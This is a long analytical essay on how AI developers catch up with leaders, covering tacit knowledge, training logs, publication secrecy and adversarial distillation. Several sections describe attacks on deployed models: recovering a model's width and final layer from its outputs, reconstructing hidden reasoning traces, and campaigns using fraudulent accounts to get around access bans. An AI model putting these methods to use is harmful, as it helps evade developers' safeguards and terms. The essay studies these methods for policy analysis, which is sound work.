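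Collins later studied a case in which Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. He attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. He also suggested that adding a little more information to experimental reports would help, so he evidently thought scientists could have written some of that knowledge down.

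*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new generation learned how, some of the skill would be lost when the people who had it died. People could still build the weapons again, but they would partly have to reinvent them.

The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* begins with the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making them detonate at every point at almost the same time.

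MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By then, designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but they said they still relied on judgement about which results to trust. They thought a new designer took about five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of everything designers knew, but had given up.

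The history of copying is the most relevant part for AI. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and helped write a manual from memory. None of these scientists knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The British also couldn't cast the explosive charges to exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

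These durations exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and also that some of the missing knowledge may have been ordinary metallurgy and engineering that someone could have written down. The designers they interviewed had a motive to stress judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. The test record also suggests that tacit knowledge mattered less. As far as is known, every other country's first test worked, and three of the four countries that went on to build hydrogen bombs moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi added in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that their research didn't rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

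Estimates for AI have the same problem as the bomb chronologies. They can include time spent getting chips, just as the chronologies include time spent getting plutonium. A company that takes a year to match a competitor's model may have spent most of that year waiting for hardware.

### What a training log contains

The published logbook for Meta's OPT-175B illustrates the skill involved in training a large model. Meta built the model to replicate GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May 2020. The log covers about eleven weeks. Susan Zhang and colleagues' paper on the model reports that they trained it on 992 chips and that, over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines.

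Training was also unstable. A model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts its training text, should fall during training. When the loss shot up instead, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate (which sets how much each step changes the weights) and continued from there. They learned to choose a copy saved before certain internal measurements had started to go wrong.

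The remedy is easy to describe, but deciding when to use it is harder. A jump in the loss may go away by itself, and going back discards work that a thousand chips have already done. An engineer who has seen many such jumps will probably decide faster and better than one who has only read about them. Publishing the log made some of this skill easier to copy, because readers can at least see how the team handled case after case, much as an apprentice would.

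Other parts of the work probably vary in how tacit they are. Software can detect a broken chip, and engineers can write down the procedure for replacing it. It is harder to write down how to predict which small-scale results will hold in a large run, because people only learn whether they were right after an expensive run, and few people have seen many of those. Nuclear designers had a similar problem, because each test was expensive and its result often had several possible explanations. Choosing a data mixture is probably somewhere in between, because a team can test mixtures on small models but still has to judge which results will carry over to a large one.

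### How long it took to copy GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities, traces how models like GPT-3 spread. It examines nine models in detail, using published papers and conversations with people in the field. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B after 23 months. It was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 specifically, and the first openly available model that was about as good.

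EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but ended up with a much smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier estimated how much OpenAI's published information helped both groups and how much the missing information held them back. The ranges in the table are his 90% confidence intervals.

| Material | Effect on EleutherAI | Effect on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings, which OpenAI published | Saved 2 weeks (0 to 6 weeks) | No estimate |
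| Training code, which OpenAI kept private | Cost 2 months (1 to 6 months) | Cost 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| A large enough dataset and the code to process it | Cost 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) | No estimate |

These are informed guesses, but the difference between the two groups suggests that a leaked file helps a less skilled group more, as long as the group has enough skill and hardware to use it. Meta's engineers could write most of the missing code themselves, so having OpenAI's code would have saved them relatively little work.

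EleutherAI worked on its software for about 14 months before releasing the model. If Cottier's two estimates can be added together, having the missing code and data would have saved about three of those months. Tacit knowledge can't explain all of the other 11, because the volunteers also had other commitments and limited access to chips.

To estimate the effect of talent, Cottier used a simple model in which a more skilled team wastes less compute. He estimated that in 2022 a leading company could have produced a GPT-3 equivalent with about $2 million of compute ($0.5–5 million), including preliminary work. Four people with two years of combined experience at that scale would have needed about $10 million ($3–30 million). He was only 70% confident that the conclusions were roughly right, and some of the leading company's advantage also came from better access to hardware.

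At face value, experience cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of five. The catch-up formula from the discussion of lags can convert this into time. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, an inexperienced team with the same budget would have to wait a little over eight months to match what the experienced team can do now. If it falls threefold a year, the wait would be almost 18 months. This assumes that the inexperienced team benefits equally from better methods, and it may not.

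Cottier concluded that access to compute was the biggest obstacle. He also thought attention mattered as much as information. DeepMind caught up quickly because it had already begun to see what larger language models could do, while Google was paying less attention. So some of the delay in copying GPT-3 came from companies that could have done it earlier but didn't try.

### Has the barrier shrunk?

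Open-weight developers have become much faster since then. OPT-175B took 23 months to match GPT-3, whereas open-weight models have typically taken about seven months to beat the records set since September 2024. DeepSeek, the best-known of these developers, said in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 that the training run had no irrecoverable jumps in loss and that the team never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model. Meta's team had done so repeatedly with OPT-175B less than three years before.

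This is good evidence that people outside the leading American companies now have the skill to run large training jobs, but weaker evidence that the job takes less skill than before. A smooth final run doesn't show how much practice came before it. Followers also now have better chips and free software for spreading a training run across thousands of them. Distillation may raise a model's scores without improving anyone's engineering. Far more companies are also trying to keep up than in 2020.

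A newcomer can also hire people who already have the skill. This may help explain how xAI nearly matched OpenAI's o3 less than a year and a half after it had only about 20 engineers, though it also had a lot of money for chips.

The evidence suggests that the barrier has shrunk a lot for well-funded companies with experienced staff, but it may not have shrunk at all for everyone else. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had involved a well-funded AI company. Training a leading model has become much more expensive since, so few small teams get to practise at that scale.

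### When agents have the skill

No study seems to have measured how AI agents change the tacit part of this work, so the effects have to be inferred. One is that agents put more of it in writing. An engineer can act on a hunch without mentioning it, but someone has to type an agent's instructions, and the agent leaves a record of its commands, code and results. If agents handle hundreds of training problems, the company ends up with something like Meta's logbook for each one.

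Such records could be more useful than the textbook that the weapons designer couldn't write. A rival that obtained them could train its own model on the examples without anyone having to turn them into general rules. The training might fail if the records showed what an agent did but not what it noticed. Even so, a company that automates its research probably has more to lose from a stolen archive than one whose best engineers keep their knowledge in their heads.

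The skill may also be in the weights of a private model. MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that tacit knowledge can't be stored or copied impersonally, which is why the Soviet team had to recreate so much of it. Weights don't fit that assumption, because anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, even though nobody can read the model's skill from it and write it down. Skill that used to leave with employees would stay at the company unless someone stole the file or the company released it. A copy might work less well elsewhere if the model had learned to work with the company's own software and hardware. A researcher at an AI safety company told Cottier that every company's hardware is somewhat different and that training has to be designed around it.

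A follower could also get the skill by paying for a public model. Iraq's nuclear programme gives reason to doubt this, because before 1991 it bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but still lacked people with the skills to use them. Unlike a furnace, however, an AI agent can supply some of the skill itself by explaining an error message, rewriting the code for a different chip and monitoring a run overnight.

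If a public agent reduced the fivefold difference between Cottier's two teams by a factor of √5 (about 2.2, or half the difference on a log scale), the inexperienced team would need about $4.5 million of compute instead of $10 million. But agents probably don't help equally with every part of the job. They can learn to fix code from the vast amount of code on the internet, but companies rarely publish logs of large training runs. An agent trained only on public material may have learned roughly what Meta's engineers knew in 2022, and much less about the problems of a current frontier run. A leading developer can train its agents on its private logs. If it sells access to those agents, competitors can use some of that experience, within the limits set by the terms of use and technical restrictions.

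People may also lose skills that they leave to agents. When the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, its weapons designers relied more on computer programs. One designer recalled that people began to believe their calculations, especially younger people after the "old timers" had left. If engineers stop diagnosing failed runs themselves, they may become worse at spotting an agent's mistakes, and they will have less to teach a new employer. A follower that has always relied on a supplier's agents would be at greater risk, because the supplier could withdraw them before the follower's own staff had learned to do the work.

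## What do papers and released products give to rivals?

A company can also learn from a competitor without hiring its staff. It can study the competitor's papers and products, and use those products in its own research.

### What leading developers stopped publishing

AI companies used to publish much more detail about their research. Google published the Transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the mix of its training data and the main training settings. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains almost none of this detail. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained to predict text and then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

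Other developers also became more secretive. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) reports that the share of new models with a disclosed size, hardware or training time peaked in 2020. It found that about 60% still had a disclosed size by 2024, but that figure includes many small developers. The frontier companies have stopped disclosing sizes altogether, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 80 of 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code.

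The share of AI conference papers with an author from industry has also fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined empirical papers at five conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that this share peaked between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers documented their methods better than before. One suggested reason is that companies now mainly release code and data that no longer give them an edge. If so, rivals who read these papers will mostly learn what the companies had little reason to keep secret.

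The best-documented change in publication policy is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers outright, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad, so it was protecting its reputation as well as its methods.

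A six-month embargo on a paper is long in an industry where the typical record lasts a little over three months, so a close competitor will often have caught up by the time the paper appears. The same embargo holds rivals back more as research speeds up.

A month before the Financial Times report, security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become considerably harder, and that he was leaving for Anthropic because of it. As he understood Anthropic's policy, it publishes safety research but keeps private its work on training better models and designing products. His case concerns security research, so it isn't direct evidence about training methods, but it shows that a company can lose a researcher to a competitor by restricting what he publishes.

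Insiders disagree about whether the secrecy matters. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that commercial pressure had reduced the sharing of research, and that this was one of the things slowing AI down. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) writes that people at top companies had usually told him the opposite, that staff move so often that companies might as well publish. But a paper also informs everyone who didn't hire the researcher, including universities and small companies that can't match the salaries. And OpenAI apparently kept o1 secret for about ten months despite the job changes.

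Much of what companies now withhold would be of little help to a rival, though. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's published training settings saved EleutherAI only about two weeks. A paper like the one on Chinchilla scaling helped far more. Rivals lose most if companies stop publishing such papers, and a count of disclosed model sizes wouldn't show whether that has happened.

### Followers still publish

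Some open-weight developers publish the details that the leaders now withhold. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model describes the architecture, the training schedule, the number of chip-hours and its methods for training with low-precision arithmetic. Two months later the company released some of the software it uses to run and train its models. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on an architecture very similar to V3's, so these reports help other followers.

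But open-weight developers don't publish everything. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, below the overall average of about 41. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and a rival may want the data more than the architecture. The overall average fell from 58 the year before, but the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, so the size of the fall doesn't mean much.

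The index is also a poor measure of leaks because it was designed to track disclosure to the public. A company earns points for describing its energy use, usage policies and economic impact, none of which would help a competitor train a better model. A company with a low score could still have published a valuable training method.

The leaders can read the followers' reports too. In Burtsev's model, a leader speeds up when it learns from its followers, and reading their reports is the most visible way to do so. A leader that publishes nothing benefits from their research without helping them. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of this research they use, since a company that hides its methods also hides where it got them. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei played down how much leaders gain this way. He expected American companies to reach similar savings through their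 own progress. He had a commercial reason to say so, but his claim is plausible for companies that already had large research programmes.

### Clues in the product

A company that publishes nothing still has to let customers use its model, and competitors can be customers. The most useful thing they learn may be that the result is possible. A research manager with ten plausible directions to fund can move people to the one a rival has just shown to work.

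Competitors can also try to work out how a model is built, for example by estimating its size from how fast it writes. A model normally has to read its active weights from memory each time it writes a token (a word or part of a word). If the servers can read 20 terabytes a second and the model writes 100 tokens a second, it can read at most 200 gigabytes per token, or about 200 billion weights at one byte each. But competitors have to guess the hardware, and some systems produce several tokens per reading, so the model could have more active weights than this calculation suggests.

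Even a published chart may leave a lot of room for error. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included a chart showing how performance improved with compute. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used it to estimate that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion weights, assuming the earlier scaling laws still applied. The estimate was about 1.1 trillion, smaller by a factor of 15, under the alternative assumption that only part of the network works on each token.

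In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and several colleagues worked out the exact internal width of OpenAI models from their answers alone. Before it writes a token, a model turns a list of h internal numbers, where h is the width, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only h independent ways. The researchers found h by collecting the scores for many prompts and counting the independent directions. For two small models, they also recovered the whole final layer for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

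A competitor would have gained little from this attack. Any experienced team can choose a model's width for itself, and neither the width nor the final layer reveals the training data or which experiments failed.

Ways of using a model are much easier to copy. United Nations University's *The Hidden Technology Transfer in the Age of AI Conversations* points out that users take good prompts and workflows from one company's model to another's. The essay has no data on how much this matters. It plausibly matters for products, since a competitor can see how a coding agent plans its work and asks for permission, then build something similar. Copying these features doesn't help the competitor train the underlying model.

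### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released two versions, o1-preview and o1-mini. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step before answering, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI showed users only a summary of each reasoning trace, partly for competitive reasons, but included a few complete traces in the announcement. It didn't explain how it rewarded the model, which algorithm it used or what problems it trained on.

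DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025 with open weights and a detailed paper. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February, which somewhat overstates R1's performance. On Epoch AI's index, R1 beat o1-mini, but no open-weight model beat the full version of o1 until July.

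DeepSeek's paper describes an experiment, R1-Zero, that applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model. The model practised on problems whose answers software could check, such as mathematics and code. For each problem, the algorithm sampled a group of answers and compared each one's score with the group's average. On AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added some worked examples before this stage and more training after it, mainly to make the model's reasoning readable and broaden its skills.

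DeepSeek invented part of this independently. It had published the group-comparison algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. After R1's release, Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is good evidence, since he had little reason to give a competitor too much credit.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably also helped. In its paper, DeepSeek credits o1 as the first model to improve results by lengthening the reasoning. Moonshot published a similar method on the same day as DeepSeek, so neither could have copied it from the other's paper, but both companies had had four months to think about o1. DeepSeek could also respond quickly because it already had a strong base model. It later put the cost of the reasoning training at about $294,000, a very small amount for a company that knows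 what to spend it on.

The hints didn't reveal the method, and some of OpenAI's earlier publications may have been misleading. In 2023 OpenAI reported good results from rewarding each correct step in a solution, which led many outsiders to guess that o1 worked this way or searched through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both approaches and reported that neither worked well for it.

Copied data can't easily explain the R1-Zero result, because in that stage DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and didn't train the model to imitate another model's reasoning. Copied data could still have contributed to the base model or to R1's other training stages, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its outputs. The most likely account is that DeepSeek already had most of the tools and learned from o1 that they were worth using at scale. Nobody can say how many months that saved, because nobody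 knows what DeepSeek would have tried next without o1.

DeepSeek's paper then made the method much easier to copy than OpenAI's announcement had, because it explained how to reward the model and described two approaches that had failed for DeepSeek. Within a week, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect for about $30 of compute, though in a small model that played a number game and was far from a frontier model.

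### A competitor's model as a research tool

A rival can also use a released model in its own research. If the leader releases an agent that writes code for experiments, a rival can use it for the same work and gain some of the leader's research speed without learning any of the leader's methods.

Rivals must pay the leader to use its models. If each researcher at a rival with 1,000 researchers matched the median OpenAI researcher's use of $600 a day, the rival would pay about $150 million over 250 working days. It would also send its code and experimental plans through a competitor's servers. Business contracts usually bar the supplier from training on such material, but a cautious company may still keep its most valuable work off those servers.

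In an example with invented numbers, the model's catch-up rate is 2 a year and the leader works at twice ordinary speed. A rival works at 0.5 times ordinary speed without AI, 0.65 times with its own agents, and 0.85 times with the leader's public agents. Switching from its own agents to the leader's cuts the gap from 0.68 years of ordinary progress to 0.58, and the lag from four months to three and a half. If the better agents also speed up copying by the same proportion as research, the gap falls to 0.44 years and the lag to about two and a half months. In this example, the rival gains more by using the leader's agents to copy faster than by using them only for its own research.

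Developers try to prevent this with terms of use and regional bans. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Read literally, this covers an engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug in a rival's training code, but such a request is hard to detect because it looks like millions of others. Regional bans are broader. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and some other countries to companies majority-owned from those countries, wherever they operate. A banned company can still try to get access through an intermediary.

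A developer can also deny a particular competitor access to its product. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Under such terms, a rival can still study the product but will find it harder to use as a tool.

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX shows how hard a refusal can be to maintain. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and in August paid $60 billion for Cursor, a popular coding tool that offered models from several developers. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together, so OpenAI would now be supplying a direct competitor if it kept offering its models there.

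On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide new ones before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them before. OpenAI didn't say it was trying to slow down SpaceX's research, although a cutoff might have had that effect.

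The cutoff never happened, as OpenAI extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the deal has stronger protections on how its models and their outputs are used, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that almost nothing is known about them. Clubic also relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public. Even under the original plan, developers could have connected Cursor to OpenAI's models by paying for their own access, so the cutoff would have been more an inconvenience than a barrier.

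Products speed up a rival's research mainly by giving it models to work with, for as long as the supplier keeps selling access. Open-weight models can be used the same way and nobody can withdraw them, but they are usually some months behind the best closed models. Papers and product clues mostly reveal past results. These can save a rival months of searching, but only an unusual paper, such as one on how to organise research agents, would also speed up the rival's later work.

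## What does a rival gain by training on another developer's outputs?

A rival can also distil a released model by training its own model on that model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models. For example, Google distils Gemini Flash from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial, and AI companies call it "adversarial distillation".

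### How it works

The rival sends the other developer's model, the teacher, a large set of questions or tasks and stores the replies. It throws out bad answers, which is easy for mathematics problems with known solutions or for code that has to pass tests. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining text one token at a time. For each token, the student's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is about 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

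In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described an early case of training on another developer's outputs. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

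An answer alone often gives the student model little to learn from. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. A student that sees only "408" has to produce the number in one step and may memorise it. A reasoning trace shows that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. Each step is easy to predict from the ones before, and the same steps work for other numbers. Longer traces also show how the teacher model checks its work and recovers from mistakes. A student trained on them learns to write out its own reasoning, so it can use more compute on hard questions.

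In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) compared training on full reasoning traces with training on answers alone, using DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public. They trained a small Qwen model on R1's output for 10,000 questions and tested it on JEEBench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The model's score rose from 28.3% to 43.7% after training on full traces, but fell to 21.6% after training on answers alone.

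Developers who distil their own models have even better material. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that authorised distillation can use the teacher's internal probabilities. These might show that the teacher gave one word a 60% chance and another 30%, whereas the finished text contains only the word it chose. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a method in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores every token, which shows the student exactly where it went wrong. Outsiders usually can't get such detailed scores from a closed model, but they can still ask it which of two answers is better and train on that judgement.

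### Training on reconstructed reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much protection developers gain by showing customers only a summary of the reasoning trace. They trained a model to turn a teacher model's visible summaries and answers into plausible full traces, then trained small student models on those traces. The reconstructed traces don't have to match the hidden ones, as long as they lead sensibly from the question to the answer.

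The teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models. The reconstructing model had learned from the traces of either R1 or a much weaker open-weight model. The table gives a Llama student's scores on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the Qwen student's scores on JEEBench.

| Extra training material | Llama on MATH500 | Qwen on JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 28.3% |
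| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| Traces reconstructed with the weak model's help | 48.3% | 31.6% |
| Traces reconstructed with R1's help | 52.4% | 43.7% |
| The weak model's own traces | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| R1's own traces | 59.6% | 43.7% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight scores of 52.4% against 16.4% on MATH500 and 31.6% against 19.7% on JEEBench. Both comparisons overstate the benefit, because the lower score in each pair comes from training that made the student model worse. Compared with no extra training, the reconstructed traces added about 10 points on MATH500 and 3 on JEEBench. In the MATH500 case, a rival would have done better to train on R1's own traces, which are free, than to use GPT-5.4 mini.

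R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so there was little reason to prefer the commercial teacher. The researchers expect reconstruction to help most when the teacher is far ahead of any model whose traces are available, as it is for a company chasing the frontier. In the runs with the weak model, which come closest to that situation, reconstructed traces beat the weak model's own traces in three of the four combinations of student and test.

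None of the student models came close to GPT-5.4 mini, which scores 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench, and their programming scores stayed flat or fell. But the 10,000 answers cost only $173, and training on 15,000 answers raised the Qwen student's MATH500 score from 71.2% to 80.8%. Hiding the reasoning trace therefore doesn't fully prevent a rival from copying the skill. It isn't clear how well the method would work for a large student that already reasons well.

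### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports an experiment with a much stronger teacher, a model of roughly GPT-6 Astra's ability. The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student, one on the exact reasoning traces and the other on what a customer would see, including the summaries. After a small amount of reinforcement learning, both copies took two cybersecurity tests.

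日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that the student trained on exact traces led by 36.0% to 26.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and by 38.4% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro. Those scores are for a budget of about 520,000 tokens, the largest in the experiment. With about 16,000 tokens, the same student lost on ExploitBench by 13.6% to 18.0%. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* likewise reports that, after the extra training, exact traces helped only at the largest budget. Perhaps that student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens on the smaller budget.

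OpenAI concluded that protecting exact traces can limit how much skill passes to a student. The results support this for long tasks, but they also suggest that the student's own practice through reinforcement learning mattered more. At the largest budget, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, a gain of 29 points. The student trained on exact traces scored 8 points higher than that after the same stage. On ExploitBench, reinforcement learning added 12 points and exact traces added 10. On both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student trained on exact traces had scored before it.

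A rival with good practice tasks and enough chips could therefore get quite far with visible outputs. The experiment doesn't measure how much either student gained from the teacher overall, because both learned from it. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to justify hiding its models' reasoning. The company plans to test other students and training methods.

### The alleged campaigns

The largest public numbers come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Toner. OpenAI told Congress that month that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models. Google reported frequent attempts to copy Gemini but didn't name the companies, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

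Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the American think tank SCSP. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million, between 22 April and 5 June 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP stresses that these are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

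If the 28.8 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each (an invented figure), they would contain 144 billion tokens, about 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little to replace a main training run, but a lot for post-training, where Zhang and colleagues saw effects from 10,000 examples. At the price they paid per answer, 28.8 million answers would cost about $500,000. Claude's larger models cost more, and long coding tasks use many more tokens, so the real bill may have been many times higher. It would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

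In September, Anthropic added that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of recovering Claude's hidden reasoning. If the first allegation is true, Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers to real customers' questions, which would be useful for training a competing product.

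OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began in early July, peaked at 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group and didn't publish how many requests succeeded.

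Even if all 16,000 had worked, they would have produced about as many traces as an academic experiment uses. Most of the material could only have helped a model later than Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests the campaign may have helped to train. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the campaign's peak.

In July, outside researchers also recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and the companies blocked the method after the researchers reported it.

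In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were relying on GPT-6 Astra.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department staff raised it with them in July, according to The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. American companies may also break a rival's terms, as OpenAI says xAI did.

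### Dates that don't fit

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The three American agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and has significantly shortened their development times, and they think the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained from other models.

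Part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek can't be right as written. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so those eight could not have helped to train the original V3 or R1.

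The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. That would explain some of the list, but not GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the alleged campaign ended in mid-2025. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024.

These errors make the list poor evidence of what went into R1, though DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. Either way, copied data can't easily explain the R1-Zero result.

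Moonshot could have used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as alleged. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 37 days before K3 came out. That would leave time to use Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but probably not in the main run. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so collection can evidently start quickly.

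The models whose outputs Moonshot allegedly trained on also include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights. Using that model is quite different from using fraudulent accounts to access Claude. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse its own software, which would have given it a research tool whether or not it also trained on the output.

### How much of the followers' progress does it explain?

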